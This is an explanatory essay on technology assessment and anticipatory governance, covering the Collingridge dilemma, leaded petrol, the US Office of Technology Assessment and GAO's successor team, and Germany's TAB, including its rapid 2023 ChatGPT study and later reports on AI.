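# Technology assessment and anticipatory governance: how democracies have tried to decide on a technology before it is deployed

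## Why it is hard to judge a technology before it is used

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform public decisions about it. It became a function of government in 1972, when the United States Congress voted to create an office for it. Several European parliaments later founded their own offices, and such work for a legislature is called parliamentary technology assessment. Democracies have also asked small groups of ordinary citizens for their judgement, and have passed laws that forbid certain products or practices until a public body approves them. The technologies have ranged from recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many of the judgements came late, and many were not binding.

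Legislators usually vote on a budget, a licence or a rule rather than on whether a technology is good or bad, so they need to know what will probably follow from each way of voting. In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, the U.S. Congress asked its new Office of Technology Assessment for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The office was to trace causes where it could, look for other technical methods and programmes that would reach the same goal, compare their effects, and point out where more research was necessary. Congress had concluded that neither the federal agencies nor its own staff could supply such information independently and in time. The office's findings were to be only "one factor" in its deliberations.

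From the start, assessment was also a way to find technologies worth encouraging. *The Genie in the Bottle*, an early commentary on the Act in the magazine Resources, pointed out that useful technologies may fail to appear because no single producer can profit from them for long, so an assessment can speed up development as well as slow it down. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes technology assessment more broadly in *Emerging technology governance* (2023), as a process that also informs public opinion, helps to direct research and brings out the hopes and worries of the people concerned.

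### The control dilemma

All of this assumes that someone can find out a technology's effects while there is still time to do something about them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted this. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) sets out a four-step argument now known as the control dilemma, or the Collingridge dilemma.

1. The harmful effects of a technology depend on how people use it, on what scale and alongside what else. They become evident only after deployment, which means use outside research and testing.
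2. Before deployment, when a change of course would cost little, nobody knows enough about those effects to justify one.
3. Deployment creates dependence. Other technologies, businesses and habits adapt to the new one, until changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.
4. The effects eventually become plain, but in Collingridge's words, which Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

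People therefore rarely have both the knowledge to judge a technology and the power to act on it at the same time. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that early knowledge is limited partly because a young technology is still changing, so what an assessor examines may differ from what people end up using.

Leaded petrol is an example of entrenchment. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop engine knock, in which fuel ignites too early, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead would do it. Ethanol was also available but was likely to be much less profitable, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the company about public health, and Midgley answered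 that it had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". By 1925, when experts debated the fuel at a one-day conference, factories had been making the additive for nearly two years and about a dozen workers had died. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted at the conference that the poisoning would come on too gradually for anyone to notice until almost every motorist was using the fuel.

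Henderson was right. The United States adopted leaded petrol and the rest of the world followed. At its peak in the mid-1970s, the fuel released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe. By then carmakers had designed engines around it and refiners had built plants to supply it. Needleman and Gee write that the American and European phase-outs came 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in 2021.

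The story fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment better than his account of ignorance. Experts had named the hazard before the fuel spread, but they lacked measurements strong enough to prevail over a company's assurances. For several decades, almost nobody outside the industry and the researchers it sponsored made any. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's concern with the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field, as when the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s produced the findings behind a mistaken limit for safe exposure. So early ignorance depends partly on who pays for the research, which a legislature can change. This is a good argument for assessors who are independent of the industry they study.

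Liebert and Schmidt (2010) raise a more philosophical objection in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, arguing that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge assumes that a technology moves from an early stage to a late one, though he is vague about where one ends and the other begins. By knowledge he means the prediction of consequences, and he places power with outsiders such as politicians. Liebert and Schmidt reply that much modern research has an explicit purpose from the start, so assessors can debate its aims and potential while funders are still setting the agenda, and that researchers can themselves alter its course. This gives assessors something to work on early, but it would have helped little with leaded petrol, whose purpose was only to make engines run more smoothly.

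### Choices that are cheap to correct

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people cannot avoid error and do best to find and correct it quickly. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, he argued, it is sensible to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light soon and cost little to repair, which he called corrigible. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, since giving them up wastes less money. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to favour systems of many small units over those with a few very large ones.

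Collingridge used electricity supply as one example. Planners who fear a shortage make generous forecasts of demand and build large power stations to meet them. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Planners then see another large power station as the cautious choice and energy saving or smaller local plants as a gamble. He found the same inflexibility in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Its signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Avoiding such technologies can raise running costs, because large units are often cheaper to run as long as the decision to build them remains sound.

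This remedy appeals to assessors because they can estimate how hard a technology will be to withdraw, whereas no one can predict what it will have done to society in thirty years. Its lead time, capital cost and need for special infrastructure are often clear at the planning stage, and they give a fair idea of how hard withdrawal will be.

Genus and Stirling are sympathetic to Collingridge and mainly criticise other scholars, who constantly cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies. They also find gaps in his work. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to share in decisions about it, but he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they would prevail against richer and better organised interests. His preference for small steps also fits poorly with problems such as climate change, which seem to require fast, large-scale change. Genus and Stirling suggest that small steps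 can add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains.

Liebert and Schmidt warn that anyone who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might develop no new technologies. That is a strong objection to requiring that a technology be correctable before it is developed, but a weaker one to using correctability to rank the available options. Leaded petrol suggests a different limit, which is that reversing a decision may not reverse its consequences. The decision to use it proved correctable in the end, and the level of lead in children's blood fell quickly after the phase-out. But lead remains in soils and sediments, and most of the damage it does to a child is permanent.

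### The pacing problem

Even a legislature that knew exactly what a technology would do might act too late, because law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. This is called the pacing problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) discusses it alongside the control dilemma and describes a conflict between information and time, because a law can take several years to pass and the technology changes in the meantime.

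The control dilemma and the pacing problem have different causes, though people often confuse them. The control dilemma comes from a lack of knowledge, so even a parliament that could legislate overnight would not know what to forbid. The pacing problem comes from slow institutions and would remain even if legislators had perfect foresight. Leaded paint also illustrates this second problem. By 1925, as Needleman and Gee recount, there was ample evidence that it poisoned children. Much of Europe and Australia banned it between 1909 and the 1930s, chiefly to protect painters, but the United States did not ban it for interior surfaces until 1971. The technology had hardly changed in that time and its harm was already known, so the delay was due to slow institutions.

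Faster lawmaking means deciding on a technology when less is known about it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed rules for a new technology may fix early assumptions in law. Waiting also has a drawback, because the paper notes that many risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, became apparent only when the systems were already in wide use. European legislators have tried to avoid both problems with "future-proof" laws, which govern a technology's uses and effects without naming particular techniques. However, the 29 European specialists whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 expected the durability of AI rules to depend more on enforcement than on scope or technical detail.

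Two ideas about when to act recur in these debates. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. How much the principle demands in practice was a central question in Europe's dispute over genetically modified crops. Anticipatory governance means building a society's capacity to steer a technology while that is still possible, through foresight, public engagement and work inside laboratories. It grew into a research programme around nanotechnology. In its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), the OECD sums up the aim as "getting ahead" of technology rather than only managing its risks.

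### Advice, consultation and prior authorisation

The instruments that democracies have used differ most in their legal force. Advice to a legislature has no legal force of its own. When an assessment office reports, members may amend a bill, quote the report in debate or ignore it. The office's influence depends on timing, reputation and politicians' willingness to listen.

Consulting citizens brings in people with no stake in the industry and no expert position to defend. In a lay panel, a small group of citizens questions experts and reports its judgement. A citizens' assembly is larger and is chosen by lot to represent the population. In *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) distinguish activities that only inform the public from those that ask for its views and those that involve it in joint work. The result of a consultation binds a government only if the government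 agreed beforehand, which is unusual. Critics whom Genus and Stirling cite complain that public engagement stays at the margins while others make the important commitments elsewhere, often earlier.

Prior authorisation, familiar from medicines, bars the use of a product or practice until a public body approves it. After the drug thalidomide left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, the United States responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required rigorous clinical trials of new drugs (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). A moratorium, a temporary halt to an activity, can have similar force if it rests on law or on an authority's refusal to process applications. A moratorium that rests on agreement lasts as long as the parties keep to it.

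Prior authorisation addresses the control dilemma more directly than the other instruments. It holds a technology at the stage where it is still easy to change, and it makes the applicant produce the missing knowledge about its effects. Henderson wanted something similar for leaded petrol. He would investigate the additive only on the assumption that nobody would introduce it generally without "absolute proof" of its safety. But a trial reveals only what happens on the scale of a trial. It would probably not have detected the lead that builds up in city soil over decades from millions of exhaust pipes.

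Legal force is also a poor guide to results. A legislature can take advice to heart, and a licensing body can approve everything that comes before it. Four facts put procedures as unlike as a Danish lay panel and an American review of AI models on a common footing:

- How far had the technology spread when the verdict came? A verdict on a laboratory technique and a verdict on a product in millions of homes sit at opposite ends of the control dilemma.
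- How long did the review take? Two years may be quick for a crop and hopeless for software, so the figure means little without the speed of the technology beside it.
- What legal force did the verdict have? It may have been a report, a recommendation that a minister had promised to answer, or a condition of lawful use.
- What did anyone do differently because of it? This is the hardest to establish, since governments like to cite advice that agrees with what they already meant to do. The best evidence is a bill that changed after the report arrived, or a product that its maker altered, delayed or withdrew.

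## The US Congress and its Office of Technology Assessment

In 1971 the United States Congress stopped a technology before anyone had put it to use. Boeing was developing a supersonic airliner, largely at public expense, and President Nixon wanted to continue. Congress refused the money, and the programme ended after about eight years without a finished aircraft. Congress needed no ban or licensing body because the project depended on funds it voted each year. Decisions that are both early and binding are rare, and this one was possible only because the government was paying. Congress could not stop a product this way when a company developed it with its own money.

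The dispute also revived an old complaint that Congress had to judge technical projects on the word of the people who wanted to build them. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces it to the early 1960s, when Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Congress could not count on the president's experts either. When some of Nixon's science advisers spoke before Congress against the airliner and a planned missile defence system, he regarded this as insubordination, and in January 1973 he abolished their committee.

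The idea of technology assessment came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science and worried about the damage technology was doing to the environment. Industry leaders suspected regulation in disguise, and critics spoke of "technology harassment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even past ones, and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. Daddario answered that he wanted information, not rules for every gadget. He and his allies increasingly presented the proposed office as a way for Congress to match the executive branch's expertise.

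That argument got the bill passed and also changed who would govern the office. The original bill let the president appoint four members of the governing board. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas warned that the president would then in effect choose the director, and the House voted for a board made up entirely of members of Congress. The House then passed the amended bill by 256 votes to 118, and Nixon signed it in October 1972.

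The board controlled the new office closely. The Act provided for an advisory council of outside experts, but the board used the council to test ideas and approved the first study, on generic drugs, without waiting for it to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975. Daddario, the office's first director, had imagined that it would watch for harmful developments and warn Congress about them. Under him it mostly answered questions from committees, which tend to ask about a technology when it is already in dispute or a vote is coming up.

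### From request to report

Under the Act, the chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either for themselves or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also order one, as could the director after consulting the board. According to *Science and Congress*, a 2004 history of the office in The New Atlantis, the staff also required the senior minority member to agree to a chair's request, and they usually consulted other committees that had a claim on the subject.

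The request then went to the board, which had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The chairmanship alternated between the chambers with each new Congress, and the director sat on the board without a vote. Once the board approved a study, a small team carried it out. The Act forbade the office to run laboratories, so the team relied on existing research, site visits, workshops and what outsiders knew. It recruited an advisory panel from opposing sides of the question. For a 1993 study of the cost of developing a drug, the panel included economists, activists and drug company officials. Contractors wrote some of the material, and outside reviewers criticised the work. The office had fewer than 200 staff and drew on perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year.

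Panel members did not have to agree, because the finished report set out several policies and the likely consequences of each without recommending any. Some members of Congress disliked this. One complained to the New York Times that members needed "clear strategic advice" and got a list. But making no recommendations let the office keep the trust of a board whose members wanted different things. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that supporters had observed both sides in a floor debate often quoting the same study.

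The staff also testified at hearings, commented on draft bills and summarized each report on a single page for members. A senator once asked John Gibbons, the director from 1979 to 1993, whether the summaries could fit on an index card, and Gibbons replied that they could, but "only with very fine print".

The office was small by Washington's standards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives its budget as $2 million in 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995, when it was about 1% of what Congress spent on itself. From 1985 Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, not counting contractors. In its mature years the office published between 20 and 30 reports a year, each costing around half a million dollars. In all, it produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings, on subjects such as coal slurry, contact lenses, hip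 fractures and Russian nuclear proliferation.

### Three studies and what followed

In 1983 a committee asked the office whether polygraphs, or lie detectors, work. The machines were decades old, and employers were already using them on their staff. The office reviewed the published research, without running tests of its own, and reported within the year. It found that in criminal investigations the polygraph detected deception better than chance, but with error rates "that could be considered significant". It found no scientific support for using the test to screen personnel for security purposes. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the machines, and The New Atlantis credits the study with a large part in the law's passage. Although the study had no legal force, it helped to roll back an established practice. The assessment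 took months and the legislation took five years, so the pacing problem in this case lay in Congress rather than in the office.

A 1994 report on the Social Security Administration had a quicker effect. The agency wanted to replace its mainframe computers with more than $1 billion of new equipment over five years. The office judged the upgrade sound but found that officials had not thought enough about how it would improve their service to the public. Congress used the report's options and, according to The New Atlantis, saved several hundred million dollars. The advice was easy to act on because, as with the airliner, the technology was not yet in place and Congress controlled the money.

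The office's most contentious work concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to defend against ballistic missiles. In April 1984, about a year after Reagan announced the plan, the office published a background paper on lasers and other beam weapons in space. A physicist under contract wrote it alone, without the usual advisory panel. He concluded that a working defence was too unlikely for the public to expect it or for the government to base policy on it. The Pentagon and the White House loudly disputed his conclusion, and the administration accused the office of exposing defence secrets. Kunkle writes that this accusation did not hold up.

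A second report in 1985 went through the full procedure and was more balanced, though it still gave supporters of the shield little hope. The third, in 1988, was about 900 pages long in its classified version and concluded that the system would at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for scaling the programme back. The shield existed only as research and plans, and Congress had founded the office to make such early judgements. This work also made the office more enemies than any other. When a technology is at an early stage, there is little evidence about it but political commitment may already be strong, so opponents of a finding can easily attribute it to prejudice.

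These are among the clearer cases. The New Atlantis also links particular laws to studies of trucking, displaced workers, defence spending after the Cold War and preventive health care. Many other reports had no visible effect. A former staff member pointed out that the office sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill or do nothing, a success that is hard to document.

### Slowness, bias and duplication

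A full OTA study typically took 18 to 24 months. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, complained that reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Roger Herdman, the office's last director, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said that researchers issued interim reports or testified on unfinished work when a committee asked. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, argued that the office dealt with slow-building problems, which she called "termites in the basement", rather than immediate threats.

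That is a good answer for many subjects. When someone mailed anthrax to Congress in 2001, members looked for the office's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction. The National Academies, the scientific bodies that critics proposed as a substitute, often took even longer. But a committee that must finish a bill this session gains little from a report staying useful for eight years, and Walker was right that much of Congress's work is of that kind.

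The suspicion of bias went back to the office's first years, when board members could place their own aides on its staff. In May 1977 Daddario resigned as director. A week later a Republican left the board, saying that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had turned the office into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied it, and Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out. The next director, Russell Peterson, took hiring away from the board. When a senator threatened to halve his budget over this, Peterson said he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. The missile defence papers revived the charge among conservatives. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in a 1984 paper that some of the staff plainly opposed Reagan's programme, though it also praised the office's quality controls. Gibbons had asked three experts to review the first missile study,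 and they commended it, but Heritage objected that they were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence.

The record does not show that the office worked for one party. Democrats objected to its reports on deregulation much as Republicans objected to those on industrial policy. Its position was still awkward, because Democrats held the House of Representatives until the office's final year and committee chairs made most of the requests. Richard Sclove made a more fundamental criticism in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Deciding which effects are relevant and how to measure them involves values, so an office that presents its analysis as simply objective misleads its readers. Even a study that ends with a neutral list of policy options has made these value judgments at the start.

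The charge that the office duplicated other agencies' work has the least evidence behind it. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that closed the office, told the House that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, "can do the same thing". But Charles Bowsher, the head of the General Accounting Office, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* that his agency lacked the expertise for most of the high-technology reports and was in no position to hire. A planning director at the Research Service said that it could not replace the office either. The Research Service's staff answered questions in days or weeks, and one who had also worked at the office recalled that anything taking two weeks at the Research Service had counted as a major project.

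### The closure

These complaints all predated 1995, but Republicans now controlled Congress. They had won both chambers in the 1994 election on a promise to cut spending, and they wanted to start with Congress's own. The office cost about $22 million a year, a trivial part of a $1.5 trillion federal budget, but abolishing a whole agency would show that they were serious.

The rules that had kept the office neutral left it with few defenders. It worked for committee chairs and senior members, so most other members never dealt with it, and the large class of newcomers barely knew it existed. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led an attempt to save a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million. The House adopted an amendment to transfer the office's functions,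 but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the Research Service, and the transfer never happened.

The staff spent the last months finishing what they could, and Herdman expected to release 60 to 65 reports that year instead of the usual 50 or so. They had to abandon other studies, including one on protection against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The office closed on 29 September 1995. Congress had stopped funding it, as it had done with the airliner, but never repealed the Act of 1972. By then several European parliaments had set up their own offices, partly on the American model, and these continued after the American office closed.

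### The auditors take over

Congress still wanted such studies, and in 2001 it told the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. GAO examined fingerprint, face and other biometric identification at the borders, consulted 35 outside experts and reported in November 2002. It continued the work on a small scale and had completed 16 assessments by April 2020. Supporters of the old office tried several times to revive it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do so, but the final budget left the money out.

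Congress chose to enlarge GAO's effort instead. In January 2019, with Congress's encouragement, GAO set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 staff in 2019 and was projected to have 175 in 2025, and that it produced 32 technology assessments in that time, on subjects such as fusion energy, vaccine development and the environmental effects of satellites. The old office published nearly as many reports in a good year. This comparison somewhat understates the GAO team's output, since the team also audits federal science programmes and had issued 67 audit reports since 2019.

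GAO has taken the complaint about slowness seriously. Its two-page "Spotlights", each summarizing a new technology, usually take three months to produce. In 2024 the team also gave more than 90 informal consultations, some of them within a day. During 2023 and 2024 GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills, and in one case they advised a committee's staff for six months while the committee prepared legislation on AI. Such advice probably reaches legislators at a more useful time than a long report does, but it leaves little public record from which to judge its influence.

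Like OTA's assessments, GAO's offer policy options rather than recommendations, but the head of GAO oversees them instead of a board of legislators. GAO often starts them on its own initiative to anticipate what several committees will need. In principle, this brings it closer to the early-warning office that Daddario wanted.

Generative AI tested how quickly GAO could assess a new technology. GAO's new team had published its first assessment of AI in 2019, and it has since covered the use of AI in drug development, medical diagnosis and natural hazard forecasting. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GAO published a Spotlight on generative AI in 2023, but its first longer report, the question-and-answer paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), appeared on 20 June 2024, almost 19 months after ChatGPT. A technology assessment of how companies train and test the models followed on 22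 October 2024 under the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By then the models had more than 100 million users. Work on that assessment ran from June to October, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*, although preparations may have started earlier. If those dates are roughly right, the study was quick, and most of the delay came before it began.

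In 2025 GAO published another assessment, on generative AI's effects on people and the environment. In May 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence*, a framework analysts can use to compare the United States with other countries on AI research, workforce, governance and economy. Its latest assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, dates from 20 November 2026 and deals with harm that is already happening. In one example, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords. Defenders have AI tools as well, but GAO found that they are difficult to test and that there is too little data and guidance on using them. Its options include more environments for testing AI and new approaches to governing its use in security. GAO's reports are not binding, and it has no say in whether a company may release a model, since federal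 review of AI models belongs to the executive branch.

The team's future is less secure than its growth suggests. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half. Congress kept it at $811.9 million for 2026, the same as the year before, but costs kept rising. In April 2026, GAO's acting head told senators that even with the increase she was requesting, the agency would have 10.2% fewer staff in 2027 than at the end of 2024 (Williams Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). The technology team also has no law of its own and relies on instructions that Congress has attached to spending bills over the years, which a later Congress could drop without debate.

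The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created, has drafted a bill to change this. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the team into law for ten years and authorise $13.4 million a year for it. The commission was still looking for sponsors in both chambers when it published its summary. The draft would give the staff "complete research independence" and let any member of Congress, not only committee chairs, ask for help. Wider access could give the team the broad following that the old office lacked in 1995, at the risk of overloading it with small requests, which was one reason for restricting access. The bill authorises the spending but does not provide it, so each Congress would still have to vote the funds, as Congress stopped doing for the Office of Technology Assessment.

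## Germany's parliamentary office and its European counterparts

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, founded the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) in 1990, five years before its American counterpart closed. TAB still operates, and it is outside the parliament's administration because the Bundestag hires a research institute to run it. Since 1990 the contractor has been a group in Karlsruhe that began as a department of a nuclear research centre and is now the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS). The Bundestag invites new bids about every five years. ITAS won the latest round in 2023, together with two partner organisations that have worked with it since 2013.

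The Bundestag (2025) writes in its handbook that it chose an outside organization to run the office because it wanted close ties to the experts Germany already had, as much administrative flexibility as possible, and less risk that the parties would interfere. The third reason brings to mind the American office's early disputes over staffing.

Members still decide what TAB studies. Each parliamentary group with seats on the research committee sends one member to a small steering group, which usually meets once a month. The steering group prepares every decision about TAB, including the choice of topics, the hiring of outside experts and the acceptance of the final report, and the full committee then votes. Any parliamentary group or committee may propose a topic. The steering group works by consensus, so the smallest opposition party has as much say as the largest governing party, but any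 one party can in principle block a subject or delay a finished report.

Once the committee accepts a report, the Bundestag prints it as an official paper and refers it to the relevant committees. Sometimes the full house debates it. In 2023, a fairly typical year, TAB completed eight projects and published five reports totaling about 1,000 pages. It also wrote ten briefs on emerging technologies, each about ten pages long, chosen from 36 outlines. It presented results in committee six times, and the Bundestag held two plenary debates on its reports, one on how algorithms in digital media shape opinion and one on data mining. Subjects that year ranged from internet voting to viruses that kill bacteria.

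The arrangement depends on the parliamentary calendar. After the early election of 2025, the Bundestag formed a new committee in May, and the steering group resumed its monthly meetings only in September. Several finished reports then came up for acceptance.

### ChatGPT in ten weeks

A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release on 30 November 2022, and by 2 February 2023 it reportedly had 100 million monthly active users. No earlier online service had grown so fast. On 10 February the research committee commissioned a study of ChatGPT and similar systems, with a special focus on schools, universities and vocational training, as TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023) records. The committee wanted the study within two months.

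The author, Steffen Albrecht, held a workshop with colleagues from ITAS on 1 February, before the paper was formally commissioned. He stopped collecting information on 24 March, apart from a few late additions, and the committee published the paper on 21 April. That was ten weeks after the commission, about twenty weeks after ChatGPT's release, and more than a year before GAO's first longer report on generative AI.

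To work this fast, TAB had to drop some of its usual methods. Albrecht (2023) writes in *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* that there was no time to commission the usual papers from outside experts. He relied mainly on published literature, two online workshops and public events. Apart from technical work, scholars had written little about ChatGPT, so he drew more than usual on social networks and online media. He compares the approach to crowdsourcing. The aim was to gather a lot of knowledge and critical questions quickly, and firm scientific evidence was secondary. The paper leaves out most of the policy options that TAB reports usually contain and offers questions for further study instead.

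Albrecht called ChatGPT a breakthrough in language processing and attributed it to a more efficient type of neural network and the huge amounts of text it could therefore be trained on. He expected such systems to automate part of the work of writing, translating and programming, including in occupations that computers had barely affected. But their answers were often false, and users would find the errors hard to spot because the answers were fluent and cited no evidence. He concluded that the systems could be used responsibly only where users could judge the answers themselves or where accuracy mattered less. He also warned of disinformation, fraud and wider inequality, and noted that a few wealthy companies increasingly controlled the research.

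He saw the most urgent regulatory needs as more openness about training data and model behaviour, ways to recognise machine-written text, and protection for users' data. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, so he asked whether German law had gaps that legislators should close in the meantime, but he did not name any.

In ten weeks, Albrecht was able to explain how the technology worked, map its likely uses and collect the objections that teachers, programmers and researchers were raising, but nobody had used it long enough for him to find out how it affected learning or jobs. Ten days before his cut-off date, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and published no technical details, so his table of leading models has question marks for its size and training data. His account of the technology's weaknesses was soon out of date, because later models have much less of the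 trouble with logic and long conversations that he described. The questions about exams, labelling and the power of a few companies have stayed more relevant.

The committee discussed the paper in public on 26 April. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2023), the agenda for that day, lists seven invited experts: Albrecht, three professors, two representatives of an AI industry association and a member of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers. The committee had taken up the subject on its own initiative, and the agenda listed no bill or motion to vote on. The Bundestag's digital committee held a separate hearing on generative AI four weeks later.

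The study had no legal force, and it reached members when millions of people were already using the product. In later accounts of its work, TAB says the study led it to decide to offer short studies on urgent subjects, called TA-Kompakt, alongside its full ones, but it does not credit the study with any change in the law. The paper was TAB's most downloaded publication of 2023, with 8,862 downloads.

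TAB has struggled to repeat that pace. It began a short study of nuclear fusion in December 2023 and planned to finish it by March 2024, but published it in January 2025. The ChatGPT paper was an offshoot of a broader project on AI in education that was already under way in February 2023. In May 2026, when many pupils had already had access to chatbots for several years of school, TAB (2026) listed that project as unfinished, with completion due later in the year.

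### France and the European Parliament

In France, members of parliament write the reports themselves, without an outside institute. The parliamentary office, OPECST, dates from 1983 and consists of 18 members of the National Assembly and 18 senators. One or more of them take charge of a subject, question experts at hearings and draft the report with help from staff and scientific advisers. A report by a politician may look less neutral than one by a research institute, but its author can then argue for it in parliament.

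Radioactive waste shows how much that can matter. In 1990 protests led the French government to suspend its search for a place to bury the most dangerous waste, and OPECST gave the problem to Christian Bataille, a Socialist deputy. He reported at the end of that year, then steered a bill through the National Assembly that became law in December 1991. The law, which still bears his name, required up to 15 years of research into several methods before parliament decided what to do. The assessment therefore shaped a binding decision before any permanent repository for this waste existed.

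The European Parliament's panel, known as STOA, follows a third design. Its members choose the subjects, as the German steering group does, but commission outside researchers to write each study, so they can look for the right specialists each time. ITAS, the institute that runs TAB, has led one of the groups that do this work. The Bundestag has the advantage of a permanent team that gets to know the members of parliament and can start on a new subject before the formal request arrives, as Albrecht did.

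Some parliaments combine these arrangements. Austria's parliament receives regular reports on emerging technologies from an institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which wrote the latest one with ITAS. *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey and colleagues, 2026) covers the period to May 2026. More than 20 such bodies belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), founded in 1990. Their staff meet online every month, and members of parliament join them at a yearly conference. EPTA colleagues also contributed to the ChatGPT study by taking part in Albrecht's second workshop, on 15 March 2023. The network's conference that October was about generative AI, and the 2024 conference was about AI and democracy.

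None of these designs guarantees that an office will survive. The Flemish Parliament in Belgium set up an assessment institute in 2000 and closed it in 2012. The Bundestag could end TAB more quietly, by letting a contract run out. So far it has shown no sign of wanting to, and the committee voted unanimously to renew the contract in 2018. The steering group may be one reason for this support, because it gives every party a member who knows the office well.

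### Informing members and changing votes

Bataille's law is an unusually clear case of influence. TAMI, a European research project that reported in 2004, sorted the effects of technology assessment into three kinds: adding to what people know, changing their attitudes, and leading them to act. If a member understands a technology better after reading a report, that is an effect of the first kind, even if their vote stays the same. A new law is an effect of the third kind, but it is hard to attribute to one report because members also hear from ministries, parties, companies and voters.

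Most of the evidence about TAB concerns the first kind. The Bundestag's handbook records how often each committee has dealt with TAB reports. From 1991 to 2009, the research committee led about half the time, and committees for subjects such as agriculture, the environment and tourism led the rest. From 2010 to 2016, the economics committee led more often than the research committee. The reports therefore reach the members who write laws in each field, not only those who oversee TAB. The figures do not show whether any of these members changed their minds.

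Members often describe the benefit as better scrutiny of the government. In one of the 2023 plenary debates, Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal Free Democrats said that parliament could perform its oversight role only with this kind of information. Scrutiny is a real use of an assessment, even though it doesn't show up in the text of a statute.

Some reports have their effect outside parliament or years later. TAB's study of recycled materials contributed to the government's work on a national circular economy strategy, and its report on cyberattacks against the food supply led to talks with federal and state authorities. The English and German versions of its 2011 study on the consequences of a long power cut were both still among TAB's ten most downloaded publications in 2023. TAB cautions that downloads do not show how closely anyone has read a report.

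### Reports on advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

TAB has published steadily on AI since the ChatGPT study, mostly after the technology was in use. Its report on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI) went before the committee in December 2025 and was published on 2 March 2026, about nine years after the first deepfakes appeared in 2017. The report covers gaps in the law and possible responses by the state, technology companies and civil society. It may still help legislators, but they can no longer decide whether deepfakes should spread.

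TAB was earlier with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It covered one type, "large action models", in a brief of about ten pages during 2024 and 2025, and pointed to problems with privacy, trust and regulation. A fuller study had to wait for the next round of topics, for which the committee collected about 50 proposals in spring 2026. On 24 June, when companies were already selling agents, it approved 12 studies, including one on the potential and risks of AI agents. TAB is to complete the 12 studies one after another by the end of 2027.

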